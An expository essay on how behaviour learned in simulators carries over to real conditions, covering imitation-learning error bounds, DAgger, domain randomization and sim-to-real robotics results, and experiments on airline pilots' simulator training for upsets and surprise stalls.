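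The lemma and the *T*²ε result give worst-case upper bounds, so they don't predict that a particular agent will fail. In many tasks, feedback brings an agent back to familiar states. If the escort boat drifts out to 390 metres, its radar shows the growing gap, it speeds up as it did in training, and a minute later it is back in the middle of its band. Ross and colleagues capture part of this with a quantity *u*, the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When ε is the error rate in the states the imitator itself reaches, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. If a wrong action causes only a small drift, *u* is small, but if it can lead to a collision, *u* may be as large as *T*, the length of the run.

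Later theoretical work suggests that quadratic growth may not be inherent to imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the number of demonstrations may need to grow only in proportion to the length of the run. Their result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner uses one rule at every step and can represent the expert's rule. The learner must also train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's choice a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did not fall further behind the expert on longer runs when they scaled the reward for length.

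Continuous actions are harder to imitate than discrete ones, because a network can pick the same button as the expert but will almost never pick exactly the same rudder angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. Even in these systems, a smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recordings can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. This happens because the recordings fit two possible systems, and copying the expert well enough for one destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands worked better than every learned policy.

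That system was designed to be difficult. Policies that committed to several actions at once did much better in it, and the group proved that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its imitator showed no such growth. So the length of a run is not enough to show that an agent will fail. It is safer to conclude that a buyer can learn little from an agent's error rate on the expert's recordings about how it will perform when it is in control.

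### Correcting the agent in the states it reaches itself

In the same paper Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. A person performs the task, and the computer records each state together with the person's action.
2. A policy trains to copy those actions.
3. The policy performs the task itself, and for every state it reaches, the person supplies the action they would have taken there.
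4. The new examples join the old ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the developers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

The training data gradually comes to include the states that the agent's own mistakes produce. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the kart hardly ever fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The controller was the same linear formula that had not improved with extra expert laps, so the improvement came from where the examples were collected.

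With enough rounds, DAgger also replaces the *T*²ε ceiling with one of about *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy over all the states collected. If *u* is 1 and ε is still 0.01, the ceiling for 100 steps falls from 100 errors to about 1 plus the constant. If mistakes are irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the ceiling quadratic again. Foster and colleagues add that, under their assumptions, correction during the agent's own runs has no general advantage over recordings, even in benign tasks. Such correction can still help, for instance when the learner uses a different rule at each step or when the agent's own runs let it explore.

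Step 3 is awkward for the person, who has to say what they would do without being in control. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that this can be dangerous on a real robot. Some versions switch control back and forth between the person and the policy, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that this can make the robot oscillate, which makes it hard to give a sensible correction. A common alternative, HG-DAgger, lets the person watch and take over when they choose. Each robot then needs its own constant supervisor, and a long takeover may take the robot far from states the policy would have reached alone.

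The timing of a takeover also affects what the agent learns. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* that correcting a robot after an error teaches it to recover as well as to do the task. If the data contains many late corrections, the robot becomes more likely to make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a boat that learned mainly from last-second human takeovers might swerve in open water.

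The group gave its operators a headset showing the robot's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, so they could step in before it made an error. On four real tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, the average success rate rose from 44.0 per cent with HG-DAgger to 70.3 per cent with the new method for one kind of policy, and from 57.8 to 76.9 per cent for another. Each condition used five correction episodes. The new method also trained the robot to prefer the person's action to its own rejected plan, so earlier intervention may account for only part of the gain.

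These results imply that some hours of human time are more useful than others for agents that train alongside people. An hour in which a captain corrects a half-trained boat that has drifted out of position supplies examples that an hour of flawless escort work cannot. The captain has to correct the boat, or at least mark what it should have done, because an imitator has nothing to copy if the captain merely shares the simulator with it. The developers also cannot collect all the corrections at the start, because each new version of the policy makes different mistakes and reaches different states.

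DAgger's guarantee also depends on the agent working in the same environment where people corrected it. Captains who always whistle could correct the boat for a year without ever showing it a silent turn. To cover silent turns, they would have to leave out the whistle on purpose or keep correcting the boat after it went to sea.

Training on the real machine also carries risks, as robot experiments by As and colleagues show. Their agents used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward each action would bring. Some of those estimates became wrong outside the simulator. Further training then reinforced actions whose reward the critic overestimated, which led the robot into states where the critic's estimates were even worse. With standard settings, training on the real machines became unstable and failed to improve the policies.

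The group got much better results by updating the policy more slowly than the critic and by starting with a stock of earlier experience. The arm then succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of real practice. People still had to reset the robots between attempts and watch for danger, which is much harder beside a moving ship than beside a laboratory bench.

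## The case that behaviour carries over within the range training covered

Many people who build simulator-trained agents would attribute the escort boat's trouble with silent turns to a gap in its training. If the captains in the simulator left out the whistle in one turn out of five, the boat would lose points whenever it relied on the whistle alone. On this view, whether behaviour carries over depends on which conditions the training included, and trainers have a good deal of control over those conditions. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that varied training can help when the real system lies within or near the variations in the simulator, but that it guarantees nothing about arbitrary conditions.

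### One policy for many worlds

The main tool is domain randomization, which works like this:

1. The trainers choose which of the simulator's settings to vary, such as friction, mass, sensor noise or the position of a camera.
2. They give each setting a range, and decide how often each value in the range should come up.
3. At the start of each episode, the computer draws a value for every setting. Together these values define one simulated world.
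4. The agent acts in that world, and the training algorithm uses the rewards from many such worlds to adjust a single policy.

The goal of training is to find the policy π that maximizes E[J(π; ξ)], where ξ is the settings drawn, J(π; ξ) is the policy's expected total reward in the world those settings define, and E is the average over draws of ξ.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the method to experiments such as one from 2017. In that experiment, a network trained only on synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Other researchers soon varied mass, friction and delays as well.

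Suppose the escort boat has to cut its engine and coast to a stop within 10 metres of a marked point. In the basic simulator it always coasts 50 metres, so cutting the engine anywhere from 40 to 60 metres before the point earns full marks, and the agent may learn to cut it at 42. The real boat coasts 56 metres, so it stops 14 metres past the point and fails.

If the coasting distance instead varies evenly between 40 and 60 metres from one episode to the next, only a cut at 50 metres works at every distance in that range. Training therefore pushes the policy towards that cut, and the real boat stops 6 metres past the point. A policy that suits only some of the coasting distances no longer earns the full score, even though the simulator's physics are no more accurate than before.

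Then weed grows on the hull, and the boat coasts only 30 metres. This is outside the training range, and the boat stops 20 metres short. The trainers could widen the range to between 20 and 80 metres, but no fixed cutting point succeeds in more than a third of the worlds in that range. Every point from 30 to 70 metres does equally well on average, so training might settle on 35. With a clean hull, the boat would then overshoot by 21 metres and fail at a task it used to manage.

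Trainers of real robots face a similar trade-off. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) write in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that the randomization range typically has to balance how widely a policy works against how well it performs. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual explanation that wider ranges cover larger simulator errors but make learning harder and can make the policy overcautious.

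A policy with memory can avoid part of this trade-off. If the boat's network receives a record of how the boat slowed in earlier manoeuvres, it can estimate how far the boat coasts today and choose the cutting point to match. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that estimates its conditions in a fraction of a second from its recent motion, and a humanoid that used the same method to walk outdoors with no change to its weights. But the ability to make this estimate is also learned, and it has been checked only within the range that training covered.

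How often a value comes up in training also matters. *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never draws anything near it, because failures in rare worlds barely lower average performance. Trainers can instead maximize performance in the worlds where the agent does worst. He and Xu consider this worthwhile when failure has serious consequences and the real conditions are unknown, and wasteful otherwise.

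A buyer who compares policies by their training scores can miss the benefit of randomization. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated drone, one with fixed physics and one with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10 per cent. The policy trained with varied physics averaged less during training, 398 points against 428, but more on 1,000 test episodes with randomized physics, 643 against 440. The test was also simulated, so it shows only that training with varied physics helps a policy handle varied physics in simulation.

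Randomization sometimes has little benefit. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies performed about equally well in simulation with or without it, and varying the strength of the motors' response had no clear benefit on the real robot.

### Variations that nobody included

Trainers can vary only the settings that a simulator has. Cha and colleagues show algebraically that changing a setting such as mass or friction has the same effect as adding a turning force at the robot's joints, and that the simulator's equations limit the form this force can take. If the difference between the simulator and the real robot has another form, no range of settings will cover it. Their example is a simplified motor model that leaves out how friction in the gears changes with speed.

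To address this, they drew random weights for a small neural network at the start of each episode and added the network's output to the forces at the joints. The policy had to cope with odd forces that nobody had described in advance. They report that a humanoid 180 centimetres tall and weighing 100 kilograms became more robust to unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and in reality.

Doing the same for people seems hard. Random forces on the ship's rudder would make its course wobble, but they would not produce a captain who signals with a lamp, or one who waits for the boat to move first. To include such captains in the simulator, someone has to think of them or meet them.

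Trainers also have to choose which settings to vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares five factors for robots that work from camera images. Varying the camera's position and the height of the table helped more than varying the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table. Varying all five together gave the best results.

### Measuring the machine and adding detail in stages

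Trainers can reduce the simulator's errors instead of covering them. They send commands to the real machine, record how it moves, and adjust the simulator until the same commands produce the same motion. He and Xu cite a four-legged robot for which randomizing the physics was enough only after researchers improved the simulated motors. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring first, then randomizing whatever remains uncertain.

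Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Crazyflow*, took the measuring approach with small drones. Their most detailed model took extensive experiments to build, but they could fit a simpler one with less than four minutes of flight data. Small omissions can matter a lot. Two other simulators left out the twist that an accelerating rotor exerts on the drone's frame, and in both the simulated drone crashed on a fast circular course that the real drone completed.

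The group then tested how well an accurate simulator could do without randomized physics. Someone threw a drone into the air, and a computer predicted what its position and motion would be half a second later. The computer trained a policy from scratch in 0.37 seconds, using starting states scattered around that prediction, and sent it to the drone by radio. The drone steadied itself in 17 of 20 throws. The group then removed one of the drone's propeller guards and fitted a lighter battery without updating the simulator, and the drone steadied itself in 16 of 20 throws.

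These policies tolerated some change in the drone's mass and balance that training had not covered. A policy that keeps correcting its course can compensate for moderate errors in the simulator's physics, which is why the textbook is right to say "near" as well as "within". But 20 throws are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A 95 per cent confidence interval for 16 successes out of 20 runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, and a drone with a true success rate of only 60 per cent would do at least this well about one time in twenty. The drop from 17 successes to 16 is also compatible with a true drop of more than 25 percentage points. Even 20 successes out of 20 would not have ruled out a failure rate of 13 per cent.

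Small samples like this are common in robotics. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 papers, the experiment isolated the effect of what the robot had carried over from earlier training, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replications.

More accurate simulation also takes more computing time. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, trained robots on quick, crude images because realistic lighting would have taken up most of the training time. One compromise is for the agent to learn the basics in a fast, simple simulator and then continue in a slower, more detailed one. As and colleagues did this with their model race car, first using a simple model of how a car moves and then one that included tyre friction.

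The change of simulator is itself a distribution shift, and learning through it was much more stable with less frequent policy updates. Trainers can use such a change as an easy test before deployment. A policy that fails when the simulated tyres start to slip will probably do poorly on a real floor. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because both simulators may leave out the same thing.

### Adding real data

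Recordings of the real task capture real conditions directly, but they take a lot of human time to make. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, combined a few of them with simulation. A robot arm had four tasks: putting an object in a bowl, pushing a cube of a named colour, opening a drawer and closing one. The researchers started from two existing models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each task, people steered the arm through 20 to 50 successful examples, and software generated 1,000 simulated examples from these.

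The policy first learned to imitate both sets of examples. It then practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while an extra term in the training formula penalised it for drifting from the real examples. With the stronger of the two models, the average success rate on the real arm was 26.7 per cent after imitating real examples only, 45.9 per cent after imitating both sets, and 66.1 per cent after the full method. Each average is based on 20 to 64 attempts per task. The group tested only one trained policy per condition, so the results do not show how much success rates would vary between training runs.

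For the bowl task, Shi and colleagues also tested conditions outside the range of the real examples. In one test they replaced the toy fruit and vegetables with objects such as gloves, and in another they moved the arm's starting position by 5 centimetres and rotated it by 30 degrees. The policy trained only on real examples got much worse under both changes, while the jointly trained policy's performance fell the least. Its simulated practice had included 25 different objects, so it had at least trained on some variety, which fits the view that carry-over depends on coverage.

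But the variety has to be of the right kind. Another policy learned the bowl task only in simulation, with 21 tabletop textures and 21 backgrounds, but learned nothing new about grasping from these visual changes. It succeeded in 7 of 64 real attempts (10.9 per cent), compared with 81.3 per cent for the jointly trained policy.

Joint training can also save human time. Building the simulator took about one working day, while collecting 200 real examples of opening the drawer took about two. With 20 real examples, the full method did better on the drawer than imitating all 200 did. Some real data is still needed. *Physical AI* cites an earlier study in which adding simulated data raised real-world performance by 38 per cent on average, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too.

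### The same range with different results

Marangola and colleagues found that two policies trained on the same range of worlds may not carry over equally well, which suggests that coverage is not the only factor. They compared two ways of training a robot arm that sees through a camera. In the usual two-phase method, a "teacher" policy first learns from the exact positions of objects, which the simulator supplies. A "student" policy that sees only camera images then learns from the teacher's corrections, as in DAgger. In the one-phase method, the policy learns directly from images by reinforcement learning.

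Both methods used the same amount of compute and the same kind of network. The table gives success rates in per cent for the versions that kept a pretrained image-processing network fixed.

| Task | One phase, simulated | One phase, real | Two phases, simulated | Two phases, real | Real attempts per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 20 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99.3 | 76.7 | 93.6 | 30.0 | 30 |
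| Insert a peg | 82.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 23.3 | 30 |

The policies scored similarly in simulation, but their real-world scores on the two harder tasks differed by more than 40 percentage points. With 30 attempts each, chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. On the easy task, the policies scored about the same at first, but when the group tried four objects that the arm had never handled, the one-phase policy lifted them in 88.8 per cent of 80 attempts and the two-phase policy in 50.0 per cent. In simulated tests outside the training range, the one-phase policies lost about 14 per cent of their success rate and the two-phase policies about 42 per cent.

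The choice of image-processing network mattered just as much. Three one-phase policies for the peg task differed only in this network. They succeeded in 82.2, 73.4 and 73.2 per cent of simulated attempts, and in 66.7, 3.3 and 10.0 per cent of real ones. These results weaken the third view but do not refute it. A buyer can learn from the training range which conditions the agent has met, but much less about which features of those conditions the agent relies on.

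Marangola and colleagues suggest that the student's weakness comes partly from the teacher acting on information the student cannot see. The same could happen when people teach agents. A captain who corrects the escort boat may be reacting to something visible through the bridge window, while the boat has only radar and a microphone. Nothing in the boat's inputs would explain the correction, and the network might associate it with whatever else was happening at the time.

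### When a quieter world is a better teacher

The third view seems to imply that training should resemble deployment as closely as possible. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found exceptions. They built 60 variations of the video games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added noise to the probabilities of what happens next, so that a ghost in Pac-Man might jump to a square it could not normally reach. One set of agents trained and was tested in the noisy game, while another trained in the ordinary game and encountered the noise only in the test.

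In many of the variations, the agents trained without the noise scored higher. The averages covered 500 trained agents, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The researchers saw the same effect when they changed how the other characters behaved, for example by training agents with ghosts that moved at random and testing them with ghosts that could teleport.

An ideal learner with unlimited practice would do at least as well by training in the game it is tested in. But these agents had 1,000 episodes and simple learning rules, and noise makes it harder to learn which actions lead to reward. With the same amount of practice, agents can learn the basics better in a calmer game.

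Agents trained without noise tended to do better when they had explored mostly the same combinations of situation and action as agents trained in the noisy game. When the two groups' exploration differed a lot, the agents trained with noise tended to do better. The relationship was modest, with rank correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares this to a tennis player who has practised only forehands indoors and will struggle if the outdoor game also needs a backhand.

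So the rule that training should match deployment combines two pieces of advice that can conflict. Training has to include the situations that call for different actions, but it doesn't have to include all the noise from the start. Calm water might well be the best place for the escort boat to learn to keep its distance. But if the captains in training always whistle, the boat never has to respond to a silent turn. *Physical AI* describes automatic domain randomization, which is one way to start with little noise and still cover the situations that matter. It starts with narrow ranges and widens each one as the policy reaches a set standard.

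The finding needs testing on harder problems before anyone relies on it. The games were small, and the main experiments used tables of values instead of neural networks. Bono and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning or the real world.

### Agents that go on learning

No training range covers everything, so developers may want to let the agent keep learning in deployment, but this can spoil behaviour that had carried over well. In more than 100 training runs on real robots, As and colleagues studied how to prevent this. In the worst case, which they call a "downward spiral", policy updates and errors in the critic's reward estimates make each other worse.

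The escort boat could enter such a spiral if its simulated hull turned more tightly than the real one. The critic would overrate late, sharp turns close to the ship, and policy updates made before the critic corrected its estimates would make those turns more likely.

As and colleagues analysed this with an approximation that holds for small errors. The distortion in one policy update is at most

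β · *c* · *q*ᴹ · *e*,

where *e* is the critic's error, *c* measures how strongly that error affects the update, and β is the size of the policy's learning step. *M* is the number of critic updates before each policy update, and *q*, a number below 1, bounds the share of the error that remains after each of them. If *q* is 0.9, a single critic update may leave 90 per cent of the error, but 20 updates leave at most 12 per cent.

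On its real robots, the group used 20 critic updates per policy update and a small step size for the policy. The standard settings, which had failed, used one critic update per policy update and the same step size for both networks. Earlier experience supplied half of the data for each update at first, and this share gradually fell to zero. When no earlier data were available, the group collected some by letting the robot act for a while without learning. The four-legged robot and the race car needed this preparation, but the robot arm learned without it.

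Stored experience has a drawback for an agent that works with people. The boat's stored experience would come from captains who always whistled when they turned. It would help keep the critic stable during the first weeks at sea, but it would also slow the boat in learning about silent turns while its mistakes are happening near real ships.

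## How well simulator training carries over for human pilots

Hamilton argues that realistic training should prepare machines as it prepares people. The argument depends on how well such training works for people, and on whether agents resemble people in whatever makes it work. Pilots are a good test of the first point, because airlines use simulators to train them for emergencies that are too dangerous to practise in flight.

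Most experiments on pilots are quasi-transfer tests, in which pilots practise in a simulator, the researchers change something, and the pilots take a test in a simulator again. These experiments can show whether pilots still respond as trained when surprised, but they do not measure carry-over to real flight. Measuring that requires testing pilots in difficult situations in real aircraft.

### Upsets in a real aeroplane

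In *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*, Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009) tested whether such training carried over to a real aeroplane. An upset is an unexpected orientation, such as upside down with the nose dropping, that threatens loss of control. One group of student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida had ten hours of classes and ten hours of practice with Microsoft Flight Simulator on desktop computers. A control group had neither. Each student then flew with a safety pilot, who put the aeroplane into four kinds of upset. The student kept their eyes closed during each one until told to open them, then tried to recover.

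The group ran the experiment twice, in different aeroplanes. In the first round, the trained students did better than the untrained ones on six of nine measures, including how soon they moved the throttle, but lost as much altitude. In the second, flown in an aerobatic Super Decathlon, the trained students lost significantly less altitude in the two upsets that began with the nose low.

Leland, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training*, then added 25 students who spent half their simulator time in a centrifuge, which can reproduce the sustained forces of a steep pull-out. The table gives the Flight Safety Foundation's (2009) published figures for the average altitude lost in the Super Decathlon, in feet. The last row is the smallest loss the researchers observed while training the safety pilots. A minus sign means the aeroplane gained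 height.

| Pilots | Nose low, upright | Nose high, upright | Nose low, inverted | Nose high, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge and desktop training | 600 | 213 | 885 | 368 |
| Desktop training only | 565 | 331 | 949 | 382 |
| No training | 728 | 340 | 1,069 | 465 |
| Safety pilots' best | 220 | −50 | 350 | −30 |

Training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained students and the safety pilots' best, and in one case almost none of it. The last row is a best case, so the gap looks larger than it would in a comparison of averages, but the classes may explain part of the gain. The averages also leave out failed recoveries. In the nose-low inverted upset, a similar share of students came too close to the aeroplane's speed limit with desktop training (6 of 25) and without training (8 of 26).

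Earlier flight tests had found even less. Rogers and colleagues describe one in which Gawron put five groups of airline pilots through upsets in a Learjet modified to handle like an airliner. The groups had different amounts of upset training or aerobatic experience, but how well they recovered did not differ significantly. In another test, by Roessingh, pilots who had practised aerobatics on desktop simulators flew no better than a control group after both groups had taken five hours of lessons in the air, though the lessons may have erased an early advantage.

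So simulator training partly carries over to real aeroplanes, at least for this difficult skill. However, these students knew that an upset was coming.

### The same emergency without a warning

Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had rehearsed them in training, but pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

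Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, measured how surprise affects pilots' recovery from a stall, in which the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from upsets and stalls in a simulator, and then each faced the same stall twice. In one test, they knew it was coming. In the other, they believed that a different experiment had started, and the stall began while they were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

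When they expected the stall, 16 of the 20 pilots began their recovery by lowering the nose, as the procedure requires, but only six did so when the stall surprised them. Fourteen met fewer of the researchers' four criteria under surprise, and none met more. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though part of that delay came from looking away. All 20 still recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so by that rough measure their ability to recover carried over, but much of the decision pattern they had practised within the past hour did not.

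An experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014), produced a similar result with 45 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. The researchers told the pilots that they were flying a routine approach to get used to the simulator, then introduced a 74-knot tailwind that led to a stall. All 45 recovered, but only 10 correctly followed the recovery procedure that the researchers had explained beforehand. Nineteen kept lowering the nose until the stall warning stopped. One pilot repeated "get the nose down" without doing it, and could not explain why afterwards.

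Surprise may not fully explain the pilots' mistakes, because they did not face a matching stall that they expected. Many also made mistakes on their first announced training run, which came later, before learning the procedure.

Training can make pilots less vulnerable. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Ten practised each failure in a block, with an explanation beforehand. The other ten faced alternating failures that varied in side and timing, and received the explanation only after a first attempt.

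All 20 pilots then faced a surprise scenario that combined the failures. One engine lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had taught either group how to land an aircraft in that state. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air. The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

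The pilots also faced an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they handled it. Varied practice helped with a new problem that drew on principles the pilots had practised, but had no detectable benefit with the unrelated fault. During training, pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the failures, which made varied practice look like the worse method.

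The new situation itself may cause these errors, but so may startle, the body's reaction to something sudden and threatening. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the two. In a simulator, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios with events such as a lightning strike, a failed display and cargo sliding towards the tail. As they flew, they pressed a button to indicate whether each number they heard was odd or even. Slower answers suggested that the event was taking up more of their attention.

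Each additional point of startle on a five-point scale was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for startle and differences between the scenarios. However, the scenarios that surprised pilots most also slowed their answers most, and the events may have been too easy to understand. Pilots with more flying hours slowed less. The button task measures spare attention, so it does not show how much startle would harm flying.

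Real emergencies may well disturb pilots more than simulated ones. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1*, David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, thinks a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in reality. Flight recorders from eight real rejected take-offs showed reaction times of 4.1 to 9.2 seconds, with an average of 6.5. The sample is small and includes no simulator runs of the same events for comparison.

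### Lessons that simulators teach by mistake

Sometimes a trained response carries over very well but is the wrong one. For many years airline simulators could not reproduce a full stall, so pilots practised responding to a stall warning. To pass, they had to recover without losing height, which meant adding power and holding the nose up. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, writes in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that he never thought anyone believed this was how to recover from a real stall. Most of his colleagues had flown military aircraft and had recovered from many stalls.

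In December 1996, a DC-8 crew deliberately stalled their aircraft during a check flight, kept the nose high, and crashed into a mountainside in Virginia. All six people on board died. The captain had much the same military background as Cox. According to Cox, a senior manager had insisted that crews recover from stalls with power, and this method appeared to work in the company's old simulator. In February 2009, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls in a stall near Buffalo, which fit the goal of level flight he had been taught in training.

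US airlines have since changed their stall training. From 1996 to 2008, stalls caused accidents to 20 large jets and turboprops in the United States. Cox reports that no airline pilot has had an accident through mismanaging a stall since 2009. That is encouraging, but other things also changed between the two periods, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new training.

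The FAA experiment also tested whether more accurate stall physics would make simulator training better. Schroeder and colleagues divided their 45 airline pilots into three groups. The first trained with the simulator's original model, in which a stalling aircraft mostly pitched and hardly rolled. The second used a model built from wind-tunnel data, computer calculations and a test pilot's judgement. The third used a model built from flight data on hundreds of real stalls. All three groups then took a check on the third group's model.

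The instructor rated every group good on average, with no significant differences between groups. The clearest difference was in low-altitude recovery time, which differed by 2.8 seconds between two of the groups. A good instructor can apparently make up for a lot of missing physics, at least when pilots are tested on an announced manoeuvre in the same simulator.

All three models shared some faults. Most of the nine test pilots who also tried them felt that the shaking before a stall was still too weak, although the researchers had more than doubled it. The simulator also cannot reproduce the forces of abrupt manoeuvres, so a pilot who pushes and pulls too hard on the controls at high altitude may feel nothing wrong and could take the habit into a real aircraft.

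Modern stall training may also teach pilots to react late to alarms, because to practise recovering from a full stall they may have to ignore alarms that they should obey in service. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* Twenty airline pilots flew the simulator past the alarms into each stall themselves. For another 20, the instructor paused the simulator with the stall already set up, and they had to recover as soon as it restarted.

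In a surprise stall afterwards, the pilots who had flown past the alarms took an average of 2.36 seconds to push the nose down, compared with 2.49 seconds for the paused group. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half a second faster to a fifth of a second slower for the pilots who had flown past the alarms, so a large delay is unlikely. They felt under more time pressure in the surprise test, but they may have learned to recognise stalls better. When the researchers simulated the shaking that comes from flying too fast, four pilots in the paused group mistook it for a stall, and none of those who had flown past the alarms did. This is only tentative evidence, because the researchers compared many measures without correcting for chance.

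Both training and testing took place in the simulator, within about an hour. Pilots had repeated the old stall exercise for years, and one harmless session does not show that ignoring alarms for years would be harmless.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Pilots do not always respond in service as they did in the simulator. Most of the pilots in these experiments were experienced professionals, yet an unfamiliar presentation often disrupted a response they had practised. Agents also lose trained responses when conditions change, so the comparison between pilots and agents is sound on this point, though it is less reassuring than people who appeal to it may expect.

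Varied training helps both human pilots and AI agents. The Delft pilots who had varied practice were slower in training but did better in the test, just as the simulated drone policy scored lower during domain randomization and higher afterwards. The reason may be similar too, since a learner has to rely on whatever stays useful when irrelevant details keep changing.

The Delft pilots had only 14 practice runs, whereas agents that start from random weights often need thousands of episodes or more. But both groups of pilots already averaged more than 7,500 flying hours, and they had handled objects all their lives. This general knowledge probably helped nine of them find a way of landing that nobody had taught them. If a network knows only its simulator, its trainers have to include such situations in training, or hope that a policy learned in other situations happens to work. General knowledge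 doesn't guarantee that people will respond correctly either, as the DC-8 captain's crash shows.

People also know what an exercise is for. The Dutch researchers told their pilots that the stall training was experimental and that in service they should rely on their own airline's training. Given that instruction, a pilot can follow one rule in the simulator and another in the aircraft. An agent rewarded for flying past alarms would learn to do so. It could learn to obey them in service only if its inputs distinguished the two settings and training rewarded the right response in each.

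Pilots can sometimes notice that they are confused and do something about it. After the surprise stall, one pilot told Landman and colleagues that he had needed a moment to think and regain control. Pilots can get better at this. For *Startle Effect Management* (2018), the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM taught 40 pilots a simple technique to use after an unexpected event. The pilots then collected information better in simulator tests, although the researchers thought a lasting effect would need more repetition.

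An ordinary policy network outputs an action for any input, however strange. Developers can add an estimate of uncertainty and a rule for handing control to a person, but they have to build and test these separately. The agent has an advantage over a pilot in that it has no body to startle, so it should not show the slowing that Chen and colleagues linked to startle. Its processing time is about the same for a lightning strike and a clear sky. A situation that differs from what they are used to can still mislead both pilots and agents.

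A licensing examiner watches a pilot for a few hours and infers that the pilot can cope with years of situations the test left out. This inference is reasonable partly because human abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who can land in a crosswind can almost certainly recognise a runway with snow on it, so no examiner needs to check. Airlines also have long experience of how people with similar results turned out. Even so, the 747 pilots could have passed a test of rehearsed emergencies and still struggled with the same emergencies in a different form.

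That inference is much weaker for an agent trained from scratch, because its abilities go together only as far as its training and design happened to link them. In Marangola and colleagues' peg experiment, one of three policies with similar scores in simulation usually succeeded on the real arm, while the other two rarely did. Three people with such similar results in practice would probably not differ that much when they first picked up a real peg. An examiner would have to test such an agent on the snowy runway, and on many other things that nobody would think to test in a person. One advantage is that a test of one copy of the agent applies to every copy with the same weights.

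Agents built on large pretrained models resemble people in several of these ways. They bring general knowledge to the simulator, their trainers can explain what an exercise is for, and they can say that something looks wrong. Their abilities are also likely to be more closely correlated than those of a network trained on a single task, because they draw on the same broad training. An examiner could therefore infer somewhat more from a short test, though still less than from the same test of a person.

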